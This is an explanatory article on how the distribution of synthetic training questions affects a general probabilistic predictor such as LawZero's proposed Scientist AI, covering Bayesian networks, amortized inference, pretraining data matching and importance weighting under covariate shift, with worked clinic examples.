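# Matching a predictor's synthetic training questions to the questions it will be asked

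## What is a question-answering predictor, and where do its training questions come from?

A question-answering predictor is a system that takes a question and returns a probability for its answer. Narrow predictors estimate, for example, a patient's risk of a disease or the chance of rain tomorrow. Some researchers now want to build general predictors, which would take almost any statement in ordinary language and return the probability that it is true. Training such a system requires many questions. Users haven't asked it any before release, so programs or other models write most of them. Developers must therefore decide which questions to write and how closely they should resemble the ones users will ask.

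### A small example

Suppose a doctor wants to know how probable it is that a patient has hepatitis (inflammation of the liver), given jaundice (yellowed skin and eyes) and a positive blood test. A question, or query, is a pair (x, y) made up of a context x and a statement y. Here x is "the patient has jaundice and a positive blood test" and y is "the patient has hepatitis". The predictor Q takes the pair and returns Q(y | x), a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how probable y is given x.

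We can use invented rates to show what the right number would be. At this clinic, 2% of patients have hepatitis. Jaundice appears in half of the patients with hepatitis and in 2% of the others. The blood test is positive for 90% of patients with hepatitis and 5% of those without it, and the two findings are independent among patients with the same disease status. We can then find the answers by counting patients in a group of 100,000.

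| What the doctor knows (x) | Patients with hepatitis | Patients without | Probability of hepatitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2,000 | 98,000 | 0.02 |
| Jaundice | 1,000 | 1,960 | 0.34 |
| Positive test | 1,800 | 4,900 | 0.27 |
| Jaundice, positive test | 900 | 98 | 0.90 |
| Jaundice, negative test | 100 | 1,862 | 0.05 |
| No jaundice, positive test | 900 | 4,802 | 0.16 |
| No jaundice, negative test | 100 | 91,238 | 0.001 |

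The table treats the rates as known, but in practice somebody has to estimate them from patient records, which leave some doubt. Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, which gives each candidate theory of the world a weight before any data arrive. The data then raise the weight of the theories that made them likely and lower the weight of the rest. The resulting set of probabilities is the Bayesian posterior. Suppose the clinic's records leave two theories equally likely, one in which jaundice appears in 50% of hepatitis patients and one in which it appears in 30%. Averaging their predictions gives 720 patients with hepatitis, jaundice and a positive test, and 98 with the same findings but no hepatitis, so the answer to the doctor's question falls from 0.90 to 0.88. A posterior can still be wrong about the world if the records are poor or the prior is bad, but it is the best answer that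 this prior and these data support, and it is the target of training.

Counting works for two findings. It becomes impractical when the world has many parts, because an exact answer has to account for every combination of the factors the question leaves unstated, and thirty yes-or-no factors already have about a billion combinations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of wet grass. It is easy to estimate the probability that the grass is wet given that it rained. It is harder to estimate the probability that it rained given that the grass is wet, because the calculation has to include snow, sleet, sprinklers and every other possible cause, alone and in combination.

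Amortized inference avoids computing each answer from scratch. Engineers train a neural network once on a large number of questions, and it then returns an approximate answer to a new question almost immediately. The method is called amortized because most of the computation happens during training and is spread over all the later answers. How good each answer is depends partly on the questions the network was trained on.

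### The training objective, and who chooses the questions

Training needs a score. For each question the developers compute a loss, a number that is zero when the predictor's answer is right and grows as the answer gets worse. The training objective is the average of these losses over the questions in training:

J(Q) = Σ q(x, y) × loss(Q; x, y)

The sum runs over all questions, and q(x, y), the training distribution, is how often each one appears in training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write the same average with π in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Training adjusts the network to reduce J.

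A predictor's score depends on q even when its answers stay the same. Suppose a network correctly answers 0.90 for jaundice with a positive test, but answers 0.25 for jaundice with a negative test, where the posterior is 0.05. If the loss is the squared difference between the answer and the posterior, it is 0 on the first question and 0.04 on the second. When nine in ten training questions are of the first kind, the average loss is 0.004, so fixing the mistake would reduce it very little. When the proportions are reversed, the average loss is 0.036.

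Somebody has to choose q, because the clinic's records and the prior don't determine it. They determine the right answer to every question the doctor could ask, but not whether training should focus on jaundice, fatigue or the side effects of a drug. Two teams with the same data and prior, and therefore the same target posterior, could still train their networks on quite different questions.

The best-known way of training a language model is to have it predict the next word of a text. Predicting each word means answering a question about what follows the words before it, and common phrases come up often because people wrote them often. The text supplies both the data about the world and the distribution of questions, so it is easy to overlook that the two are separate. A predictor has no such default distribution when it learns from synthetic questions, meaning questions written by a program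 or model rather than asked by a user who wants to know the answer.

### The Scientist AI

The running example is the Scientist AI, a plan for a general predictor from LawZero, a Montreal non-profit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. For safety, Bengio and his co-authors want a system that models the world without acquiring goals of its own. Among other uses, it could estimate the harm in an action that another AI system proposes. The plan has two versions, which treat training questions somewhat differently.

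The system in the 2025 proposal has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model learns from observed data and generates theories, in the form of causal models, roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Each sample from it describes part of a causal model and gives some statements about the world, whether each is true, and which of them cause which. Developers train the inference machine, a second network that answers questions, on these samples as synthetic data. Bengio and colleagues say that this training could in principle use synthetic data alone, though developers could add real data.

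They argue for the split on the grounds that describing how the world works takes much less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, while strong play takes a large neural network, which can learn from as many simulated games as its owners can run. Scarce real data would be used to find the right theories, and computing power would be used to learn to answer questions from them. They acknowledge a major limitation. This style of training has worked best in games and simulations, where the designers already have the rules, and has generally done less well where a system must first learn the world model. The methods for sampling theories from a posterior have so far handled only short theories in narrow domains.

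The proposal's training methods do not need examples drawn from any particular distribution. Developers can train the network on whatever settings of the variables they like, for instance those where its current approximation is poor. This freedom is useful, but it bears directly on q because the method does not determine which questions to train on.

The 2026 paper mostly leaves out the two networks and describes a predictor Q trained towards the posterior on a fixed dataset. The dataset contains two kinds of statements, written in ordinary language, mathematics or code. Factual observations record direct measurements, the output of programs and proven results. Everything else is recorded as a communication act, which states that a certain source made a certain claim at a certain time, without stating whether the claim is true. A question is again a pair (x, y), usually with a short y and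 a context x that lists conditions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", to which the predictor might assign a probability of 0.05. A language model's probabilities, by contrast, measure how likely one string of words is to follow another.

Bengio and colleagues require the training objective in the 2026 paper to be zero when the predictor matches the posterior on every question, and greater than zero otherwise. If the objective is an average, that can hold only when q gives every question at least a little weight, since a question that never comes up in training adds nothing to the loss however badly the predictor answers it. They place two explicit conditions on q. It must give a minimum share to the questions the system uses to check for harm. It must also treat alike any questions that differ only by a swap of future outcomes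 between which the prior makes no distinction, so that the choice of questions does not smuggle in a preference for one future over another. Neither condition says how much training should go to medicine, let alone to jaundice. (The paper's argument for accuracy does assume that the predictor comes close to the posterior on the questions it meets in use.)

All of this is a proposal. The 2026 paper states requirements and proves results that depend on them, but it reports no trained system, gives no finished algorithm for sorting the data into the two kinds, and leaves empirical validation to future work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio agreed that the plan was to build a "scrappy" early version first, and said the mathematics probably would not apply to it. In September, LawZero (2026) described the Scientist AI as still in development. Claims about how the choice of questions would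 affect it are therefore inferences from the design and from experience with other systems.

### Three places to get questions

Logs are records of what users have asked a system, or an earlier one like it, such as every query a hospital's doctors typed last year. An anticipated-use scenario is a written description of who will use the system, for what, and what they will ask. For example, it might describe a night-shift nurse deciding whether to wake the consultant. People or models then write questions based on the scenario. In automatic generation, a program assembles questions from a list of variables or from samples of a world model, as in the 2025 proposal.

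Any rule for generating questions automatically is a choice of q. The clinic has three yes-or-no variables: hepatitis, jaundice and the test result. Any one of them can be y, and each of the other two can be known to be true, known to be false or unknown, which gives 27 possible questions. If a program draws from these evenly, two thirds of its training questions will be about the probability of jaundice or of a positive test, which the doctor can usually find out by looking at the patient or the lab report. If the program instead simulates patients and asks about hepatitis given both findings, about 91% of its questions will concern patients with no jaundice and a negative test, because most patients are like that, and 1% will concern patients with jaundice and a positive test. With 20 findings instead of two, the program that draws evenly has about 73 billion possible questions, too many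 to cover in training.

### Why a question needs an answer, or something in its place

The network takes a question as input and produces a number. Training requires something to compare that number with, because otherwise there is no loss to determine how to adjust the network. Developers usually use a reference answer, which is the answer or probability against which they score the predictor.

The reference answer can be whether a simulated patient has the disease, rather than the posterior, which is infeasible to compute. Suppose the world model generates a patient with jaundice, a positive test and hepatitis. The network receives the two findings, and its loss is the squared distance between its answer and 1. For a simulated patient without hepatitis, the loss is the squared distance from 0. Over many patients with these two findings, the single answer with the lowest average loss is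 the share who have hepatitis, 900 out of 998, or 0.90. The network therefore approaches the right probability even though each reference answer is only a yes or no.

Another remedy is to check whether the network's answers are consistent with each other. The probability of hepatitis (0.02) times the probability of jaundice in a hepatitis patient (0.5) is 0.01, the probability of having both. The probability of jaundice times the probability of hepatitis given jaundice must also equal 0.01. If the network answers 0.03 and 0.60 to those two questions, the product is 0.018, and training can shrink the gap without anyone supplying either answer. This check alone is not enough, since 0.02 and 0.50 would also pass, but only the correct pair, 0.0296 and 0.34, passes both this check and the matching one for patients without hepatitis. The 2025 proposal relies on a signal of this general type, a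 function that measures how well the network matches the target distribution on generated data. Bengio and colleagues conclude that computing power, not the supply of human answers, would limit the network's accuracy.

The difficulty is greater outside mathematics and measurement. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that most topics of interest, such as what people want or how societies behave, have no established truth to train on, only what various people have said. The 2026 design uses an indirect training signal for truth. When a record states that someone claimed the Earth is flat, training has to include the statement "the Earth is flat" among the possible explanations of the record, alongside others that a helper model, the Explainer, proposes. The predictor must then give that statement a probability, and it does better when its probabilities jointly account for everything that people wrote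 and instruments measured. Bengio and colleagues list as an assumption that this signal will determine a statement's intended meaning even in fields with few hard facts, and they leave it for others to test.

A simulated patient comes with an answer, but that answer is only as good as the world model. The 2025 proposal warns that when a model is overconfident, training on its simulations can amplify even rare errors. A doctor's logged question is certainly one that somebody wanted answered, but it usually has no outcome recorded. Before the clinic can include the question in the average, it has to find out what happened to the patient, or get an answer or some other training signal from a model.

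## When does the choice of training questions change the answers?

Two networks trained on different questions give the same answers if both match the posterior. The choice of training questions matters when something prevents a full match, such as too little data, a model of the wrong form, or a network that is too small.

### Scoring a model on the questions people ask

Greiner, Grove and Schuurmans (1997), in *Learning Bayesian Nets that Perform Well*, studied the problem for Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives its probability for every combination of values of the variables with arrows into it, and together the tables determine an answer to any question about the variables. Greiner and colleagues wanted to judge such a model by its accuracy on the questions that users will put to it. With λ for the deployed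 distribution, or how often users ask each question, their score is

err(Q) = Σ λ(x, y) × [Q(y | x) − p(y | x)]²

where p(y | x) is the true probability. A score of 0 is perfect. This is the training objective J with λ in place of q, and with the squared distance from the true probability as the loss. λ need not follow how common things are in the world, since doctors may often ask about a disease that few patients have.

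Developers more often fit Bayesian networks by likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the records it learns from. They sum the log probability of each patient's complete record. This sum does not depend on λ, so a model's likelihood is the same whatever its users want to know.

The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose the clinic's doctor only asks about patients with jaundice and a positive test, for whom the probability of hepatitis is 0.90. Model 1 has the right probability of hepatitis for all four combinations of findings, but it assigns the combinations equal frequencies, although 91% of the clinic's patients have no jaundice and a negative test. Model 2 has the right frequencies for the findings and the right probability of hepatitis for the other three combinations, but it gives 0.70 for patients with jaundice and a positive test. On the doctor's question, Model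 1 scores 0 and Model 2 scores 0.04. Yet the log-likelihood of Model 1 falls short of the best possible by about 1.02 per patient, against 0.001 for Model 2, so a developer who went by likelihood would choose Model 2.

Greiner and colleagues make their case with a similar pair of models. Model 2 is the wrong choice for this doctor, but a clinic that also wanted to know how common jaundice is would be right to prefer it, because Model 1 estimates the prevalence at 0.50 when it is actually 0.03.

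### When the mix makes no difference

Greiner and colleagues first observe that a model which reproduces the true distribution has the best possible score for every λ. The score is a weighted sum of squared errors, so it is zero when every error is zero, whatever the weights. So if a learning method gets closer and closer to the truth as its data grow, the question mix eventually stops mattering. But a model can be perfect on the questions people ask and badly wrong about everything else, as Model 1 is.

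The same reasoning applies to a neural network trained on J. If the network can match the posterior on all questions at once, and q gives each of them some weight, then the best network is the same for every q, and q affects only how quickly training reaches it. If the network can't do this, reducing the error on some questions means accepting more error on others, and q determines how training balances them.

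As an extreme example, suppose a network is so limited that it has to give the same answer to two questions. One is about jaundice with a positive test, where the posterior is 0.90, and the other is about jaundice with a negative test, where it is 0.05. The answer with the lowest average squared error is 0.815 if nine in ten training questions are of the first kind, and 0.135 if nine in ten are of the second. Developers can move the answer between these values by writing different questions or by giving some of the existing ones more weight in the average.

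The world model in the 2025 Scientist AI proposal can generate plenty of simulated cases, so a shortage of training cases may not be the main problem. But a finite network is unlikely to match the posterior on every question it could be asked, so the choice of training questions probably affects its answers.

### A model of the wrong form

The choice of training questions can have a surprisingly large effect. Greiner and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no variables, A, X and C. For illustration, let A be a gene that half of all patients carry, and C a disease that every carrier has and nobody else gets. X is whether the patient was born in the first half of the year, which has a 50% chance and is unrelated to the other two. The developer has wrongly assumed a chain, A → X → C, in which the gene can affect the disease only through the date of birth. Users ask equally often how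 probable the disease is with the gene and how probable it is without the gene. The right answers are 1 and 0.

In this chain, the answer to the first question is

Q(C | A) = Q(X | A) × Q(C | X) + Q(not X | A) × Q(C | not X)

The obvious way to fill in the tables is to count patients. Half of the carriers were born in the first half of the year, and so were half of the non-carriers. Half of the people born in the first half of the year have the disease, as do half of those born later. All four numbers are therefore 0.5, and the answer is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The answer without the gene is also 0.5. The score is

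½ × (0.5 − 1)² + ½ × (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25

A model that answered 0.5 for every patient would do just as well. Collecting more records doesn't help, because they only confirm that each of the four numbers is 0.5.

Suppose the developer now chooses the four numbers to get the two answers right. The tables give X probability 1 with the gene and 0 without it, and give C probability 1 with X and 0 without it. The answer with the gene becomes 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, the answer without it becomes 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, and the score is 0. X now passes the gene's value to the disease. The tables are absurd as a description of birthdays, since they imply that every carrier was born in the first half of the year.

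This does harm only when somebody asks about birthdays. If a fraction w of the questions are about whether a patient with or without the gene was born in the first half of the year, the model fitted to the original questions scores 0.25 × w, and the model based on counting scores 0.25 × (1 − w). Lower scores are better, so the fitted model is better when fewer than half of the questions are about birthdays and worse when more than half are. How well fitting to the questions works therefore depends on how well the developer knows what people will ask.

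Greiner and colleagues prove that estimating a network's score to within 0.5 is NP-hard in general (no fast method is known, and most experts doubt there is one). They also prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find tables close to the best for a given diagram. By contrast, simple counting gives the tables with the highest likelihood. They suggest adjusting the tables in small steps that reduce the error on sample questions, much as neural networks are trained, though this may settle on tables that are better than similar ones but not the best overall.

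The number of questions needed to measure the score is less of an obstacle. By their bound, 738 questions sampled at random from λ, each with its correct probability, are enough to estimate a fixed model's score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, no matter how many possible questions there are. Choosing a model because it does well on the sample requires more questions.

### Too little data

When the diagram is right, counting eventually reaches the truth. But Greiner and colleagues show that when records are limited, estimating the answers to users' questions directly can be either a mistake or a great help. In their examples, one method fills in the whole diagram by counting and reads the answers off it. The other ignores the diagram and estimates each answer from the records that match the question.

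In the first example, the developer does better to model the clinic without regard to the question users will ask. A disease C has arrows to n findings, which are independent of each other among patients with the same disease status. Users ask only how probable the disease is when all the findings are absent. Suppose there are 20 findings, half of the patients have the disease, and each finding is absent in 40% of those patients and 50% of the others. Only about one patient in two million lacks all 20 findings, so the direct method may need millions of records to find even one such patient. The diagram needs just 41 numbers: how common the disease is, and how often each finding is absent with the disease and without it. A few hundred patients are enough to estimate each number fairly well, and multiplying them out gives the answer, about 0.01.

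The second example reverses the arrows, so that all n findings point to C. Users again ask only how probable C is when nothing else is known. The table for C now needs a separate entry for every combination of findings, which is 1,048,576 entries for 20 findings. A thousand patients can fill at most a thousand entries. A common remedy, the Laplace adjustment, starts each entry at 0.5 and changes it as matching records come in. Almost all the entries stay at 0.5, so the model's answer stays close to 0.5 too. In Greiner and colleagues' version, the true answer is 0.25. The direct method uses the fraction of the thousand patients who have C, which is usually within about 0.03 of the true answer.

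The diagram is correct in both cases, but it helps when it reduces the problem to 41 numbers and hurts when it requires a million. Greiner and colleagues leave open the general question of whether to trust the diagram or the question distribution when the sample is small. They do identify one use of λ that is always safe when the diagram is correct. The developer can skip estimating any part of the diagram that cannot affect the answers to users' questions. Greiner and colleagues also caution against fitting a model only to the questions seen so far, because they think a learner should be able to handle other questions too, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate on the familiar ones.

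### A network that is too small

Limited capacity creates the same kind of trade-off in a neural network. *A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) uses this to explain why people give too little weight to prior probabilities, such as how common a disease is, in some studies and too little weight to new evidence in others. The theory is that the brain answers such questions with something like an amortized network, adjusted so that its answers are close to the posterior on average over the questions it receives. Because its capacity is limited, it becomes more accurate on frequent questions than on rare ones.

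Dasgupta's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, which includes this work, describes simulations with very small networks. The questions came from 15 earlier experiments with two urns, one holding mostly red balls and the other mostly blue. Someone draws balls from one urn, and the task is to say how likely it is that they came from each. A network with two hidden units (the internal units between input and output) responded too weakly to evidence, as people do. Once the true odds passed about 150 to 1, its answer barely changed as the evidence grew stronger. A network with eight hidden units, trained on the same questions, was almost exactly right.

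Dasgupta then trained the two-unit network on a different mix, in which the balls gave almost no indication of which urn they came from in 90% of the questions. Tested on the original questions, the network gave answers between roughly 0.27 and 0.73 even when the evidence was overwhelming. It was still nearly correct when the right answer was close to 0.5, as it had been for most of its training questions.

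To test the theory on people, the researchers recruited 201 participants online. In each round, a wheel of fortune selected one of two urns, and participants saw a ball drawn from it and judged which urn it came from. The sizes of the wheel's sections gave the prior, and the colours in each urn determined how much the ball revealed. For the first 80 rounds, one group had informative wheels, which favoured one urn with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, and nearly balanced urns, with 50 or 60% of the balls in one colour. The other group had nearly balanced wheels, with probabilities of 0.5 or 0.6, and informative urns, with 70, 80 or 90% of the balls in one colour. Both groups then did the same 20 test rounds, half with informative wheels and half with informative urns.

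The researchers estimated how much weight each group gave to the wheel and to the ball, where Bayes' rule gives each a weight of 1. They also ran the same rounds with 40 simulated participants, each a small network.

| Training rounds | People: wheel | People: ball | Networks: wheel | Networks: ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative wheels | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Informative urns | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

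Each group gave more weight to whatever had been informative in training, as the theory predicts, but the effect on people was modest. In a round where the wheel favours the left urn by 60 to 40 and the ball has a colour that makes up 80% of the right urn and 20% of the left, the correct probability for the right urn is 0.73. The weights in the table imply an answer of 0.65 from the first group and 0.72 from the second. The networks shifted much more than people did, so the theory correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. Another possible explanation for the human results is that people had just got used to looking at the more useful part of the screen. The simulations are more direct evidence for the design of predictors.

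Another of Dasgupta's simulations has a practical lesson for anyone who writes training questions. It uses a well-known puzzle in which 85% of a city's taxis are blue and 15% are green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time identifies the taxi in an accident as green. The correct probability that it was green is 0.41, but many people answer as though the 85% made no difference. A network that had seen only one split between the colours during training gave the same answers when the split changed. A network that had seen two different splits did respond to the change, though less than it should have. (Dasgupta notes that real people have met many other base rates before, so the first case is deliberately extreme.)

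A question generator could easily cause the same failure. If every simulated patient comes from a clinic where 2% of people have hepatitis, nothing in training teaches the network how to answer a question about a clinic where 20% do. A larger network wouldn't solve this. Greiner and colleagues' first observation helps a trained network only if q includes the relevant questions, and here q gives them no weight.

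### Matching training text to tests in language models

The mix might matter less for language models because they are vastly larger than the networks in these simulations. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, measured how much it matters in pretraining, the long first stage of training on next-word prediction. They filtered collections of web pages, keeping those most similar to the practice questions for ten standard tests, and scored the models on separate questions.

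To select text, the researchers first use an existing model to turn each practice question, and each document in a sample of 10 million, into a list of numbers. The lists are close together when the texts are similar. A document gets a high score if it is among the nearest to any single question. Rewarding documents that were moderately close to many questions worked less well. The researchers then train a small classifier to predict these scores, run it on the whole collection, and keep the top 10% of the text.

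They trained more than 500 models this way and on other selections of the same text. To reach the same average test results as models trained on matched text, models trained with the best existing selection methods needed 1.8 to 2.8 times as much computing power, and models trained on unselected text needed 4.7 times as much. Models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), averaged 66.5% on the ten tests with matched text, 64.8% with a leading general-purpose selection and 63.3% with unselected text.

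On 39 other tests, the same matched model averaged 44.2, below the 46.3 of the general-purpose selection. Matching to a single test did more harm. A smaller training run matched to a test about everyday situations scored 28.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects where guessing gives 25%. A run matched to MMLU itself scored 53.0%, and one matched to all ten tests scored 48.9%. Mizrahi and colleagues also matched to the 39 other tests and scored the model on the original ten. This did about as well as the general-purpose selection or slightly better, and it improved as they added more tests beyond the first five. Matching to many tests thus gave up some of the gain from matching to one, but avoided most of the loss on other tests.

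Larger models did best with looser matching. When training used 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, keeping only the closest 3% of the text worked best. The best share rose to 10% at around 10²² operations and 30% at 10²³, though the last figure is a projection from curves fitted to smaller models. By the fitted formula, each tenfold increase in operations multiplies the best share by about 1.8. The best share rose much more slowly when the researchers held a model's size fixed and gave it more text. This suggests that size matters more than the amount of text in making broader training worthwhile, as one would expect if the underlying problem is limited capacity.

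This points in the same direction as Greiner and colleagues' first observation. It does not show that the mix stops mattering for large models, because matched text still led the general-purpose selection by 1.7 points at the largest scale Mizrahi and colleagues tested, about 6 × 10²² operations. The models were small by current standards, learned only from English text, and had no training after the first stage, so it is unclear how much of the gain would last in a finished system.

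The result is also hard to apply to a predictor with a fixed dataset, because choosing web pages changes both the facts that a model sees and the kinds of prediction it practises. The savings over unselected text differed widely between tests, from 10.4 times on a test of school science to 1.8 times on one that depends mostly on understanding sentences. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that matching works best when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents, which would mean that much of the benefit comes from the facts. In the 2026 version of the Scientist AI, the facts stay the same whatever questions the developers choose. Changing the questions would change only what the network practises, so the gain could be considerably smaller.

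## What does accuracy on training questions guarantee for deployed ones?

Before release, developers can measure a predictor's error on training questions, but not on the questions its users will ask. A low training error still limits the error in use, but how tightly depends on the density ratio λ/q, which measures how much more common each kind of question is in use than in training.

### How far error in use can exceed training error

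Let e be the average error on one kind of question, for instance the squared distance between the predictor's answer and the posterior. Summing over all kinds of question gives the two averages:

training error = Σ q × e

deployed error = Σ λ × e = Σ (λ / q) × q × e

Suppose the density ratio λ / q never exceeds some number C. Errors can't be negative, so putting C in place of every ratio can only make the second sum larger. Therefore

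deployed error ≤ C × training error

C is 1 when the two distributions are the same, and larger otherwise. In the clinic's program, which simulates patients and asks about hepatitis given both findings, about 1% of the questions concern patients with jaundice and a positive test. If half of the doctor's questions concern such patients, the density ratio for them is 50, and with a training error of 0.0001 the deployed error can be as high as 0.005. It reaches 0.005 only if all the mistakes fall on these patients, for example if the predictor answers 0.80 where the posterior is 0.90 and is right about everyone else. If the mistakes are spread evenly, the deployed error is also 0.0001.

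The bound becomes weak when a kind of question is very rare in training. Suppose questions about an unusual liver disease make up 1 in 100,000 training questions and 1 in 1,000 deployed ones, and the predictor gets them completely wrong, with a squared error of 1. This adds 0.00001 to the training error and 0.001 to the deployed error. Developers are unlikely to notice the increase in training error, because if they test the predictor on 10,000 questions drawn from q, there is a 90% chance that none of them is about the disease.

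Even the deployed error of 0.001 looks small because it is an average over everyone who uses the system, but the people who ask about this disease get a wrong answer every time. To rule that out, the developers need to bound the error on this kind of question alone. That error is at most the training error divided by q, so guaranteeing a squared error below 0.01 on the disease requires a training error below one in ten million.

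If a kind of question has no weight in q, there is no bound at all. The predictor could give any answer to it without changing the training error. (Squared error can't exceed 1, so the damage to the deployed average is at most λ, but that would be true of an untrained network as well. Under a logarithmic loss, which grows without limit as a confident answer gets worse, even this cap disappears.)

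The kinds also have to be narrow enough. Suppose questions about jaundice make up 10% of both training and use, so their ratio is 1. If the training questions are nearly all about adults and the real ones nearly all about newborns, the ratio for newborns is much higher, and the bound calculated from the broad category is wrong. The bound also uses the network's true average score over q, which can be higher than its score on the particular questions it has practised.

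### Weighting the training questions

Developers who know λ can correct for the difference without writing new questions. They multiply the loss on each training question by its density ratio, so that a question twice as common in use as in training counts double. The training distribution then cancels out:

Σ q × (λ / q) × loss = Σ λ × loss

Shimodaira proposed this correction, which statisticians call importance weighting, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Under covariate shift, the mix of questions changes but the right answer to each question stays the same, as it does for a predictor whose target is a fixed posterior. Shimodaira's analysis matches Greiner and colleagues' first observation that if the model can represent the truth, ordinary training learns it without weighting, and weighting mostly adds noise.

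The noise can be large. In the clinic example, suppose half of the doctor's questions to the program are about patients who have jaundice and a positive test.

| Kind of patient | Share of training (q) | Share of use (λ) | Weight (λ / q) | Number in 100,000 training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaundice, positive test | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | 1,000 |
| All others | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 99,000 |

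Half of the weighted average now depends on only 1,000 questions. If a few more of those simulated patients than expected happen to have hepatitis, the whole average moves. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the table, the effective sample size is 100,000² / 2,525,000, or about 3,960. The weighted average of 100,000 questions is about as noisy as a plain average of 3,960 questions drawn from λ, provided the losses vary about equally within both kinds of question. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) uses learning theory to link a larger effective sample size to a tighter guarantee on a model's error in use.

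The effective sample size can be large even when the sample has few or no questions on a topic. In the example of the unusual liver disease, the weights are 100 for questions about the disease and about 1 for everything else, so 100,000 questions have an effective size of about 91,000. Yet on average only one of them concerns the disease, and there is a 37% chance that none does, in which case weighting can't make up for the missing questions.

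Some developers limit the noise by capping the weights, which is called clipping. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for such methods, which is that the average squared weight controls how much the weighted loss varies. In the clinic example, a cap of 10 would raise the effective sample size to about 28,700. But patients with jaundice and a positive test would then make up a sixth of the weighted average instead of half, so training would no longer match the doctor's actual questions.

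The guarantees are also weaker if the density ratio has no upper limit. This can happen when the variety of questions is endless and the rarer kinds become scarce faster in training than in use. Much of the existing theory assumes that the ratio is bounded or known exactly, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026). *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023), drawing on earlier work by Cortes and colleagues, gives an upper bound on the gap between measured and true error. For n training examples, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) if the weights are bounded and n^(−3/8) if they are not. Reducing it to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many examples with bounded weights and about 460 times as many with unbounded weights.

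Finally, developers have to find the weights. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, call accurate estimation of the ratio one of the key tasks. They estimate it directly because the naive method, dividing separate estimates of the training and deployed distributions, relies on two quantities that are each hard to estimate. Developers who generate their own questions can usually work out q from the program. They can also avoid weighting by generating the questions in the right proportions from the start. In either case they need λ, which they don't know before release.

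### A unique optimum over a very long list

The 2026 Scientist AI paper by Bengio and colleagues first considers perfect training. Its Requirement 3.34 is that only the posterior has zero loss, so a predictor that differs from the posterior on even one question must score worse. The questions come from a countable family, meaning they could be numbered one after another, and each has a limited length. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens, and if even a minute fraction of these are meaningful questions, no training run could cover them all.

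When Bengio and colleagues discuss safety questions, they write J as an average over q. In that form, every question on the list needs some weight, unless its answer also enters the loss for another question, as happens in a consistency check. But the weights have to add up to 1, so at most a billion questions can have a weight of one in a billion or more. Nearly all the others must have far less. Bengio and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from the arithmetic of averages.

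The requirement can therefore hold exactly and still barely constrain most answers. If a question has a weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a predictor can be completely wrong about it and still have a loss within 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of zero. The question will almost certainly never appear among a trillion training questions.

Consistency checks could help, because they tie the answers to rare questions to the answers to common ones. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests whether current language models give consistent probabilities, describes the check that matters most for the Scientist AI. A predictor can answer a question directly, or it can consider possible explanations and average over them. A well-trained one should get the same result both ways, as the law of total probability requires:

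P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

where the sum runs over the possible explanations z. At the clinic, the probability of jaundice should equal 0.02 × 0.5 for patients with hepatitis plus 0.98 × 0.02 for the rest, or 0.0296. A network that had practised the questions on the right could use the check to correct its answer to the one on the left. But the check has to come up in training too, and there are even more possible checks than questions. Developers face the same choice again, this time about which checks to practise.

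### Convergence on the questions people ask

Bengio and colleagues link training to use with Assumption 4.13, which concerns λ directly. They assume that, as training continues, the share of deployed questions whose answers differ from the posterior by more than δ goes to zero, even as δ itself shrinks to zero.

A bounded density ratio would be one way to justify this. An answer off by more than δ has a squared error above δ², so the share of deployed questions with such answers is at most the deployed error divided by δ². By the earlier bound, it is then at most

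C × training error / δ²

If C is 100 and the training error is one in a million, at most 1% of deployed questions can have answers off by more than 0.1. This share goes to zero as the training error does. In the limit, q only needs to give some weight to everything users ask, but without a known C, we can't tell how much training will be needed.

Bengio and colleagues don't derive the assumption, and they don't prove that training will bring J close to zero. They require the training mix to give questions about harm a minimum share and to treat futures equally when the prior does not distinguish them, but these two conditions don't limit how far λ can differ from q in general.

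From Assumption 4.13 they derive a property called epistemic caution, which is meant to exclude confident mistakes. For a chosen tolerance ρ, the predictor fails on a question in two cases:

- its answer is above 1 − ρ/2 but the posterior is below 1 − ρ
- its answer is below ρ/2 but the posterior is above ρ

With ρ = 0.1, a predictor fails on a question if it answers more than 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, or less than 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.10. It would fail if it told the doctor that a patient with jaundice has a 2% chance of hepatitis, since the posterior is 0.34. Answering 0.70 when the posterior is 0.90 would not count as a failure, although the doctor might well act differently as a result. A predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every choice of ρ, the share of deployed questions on which it fails goes to zero with more training.

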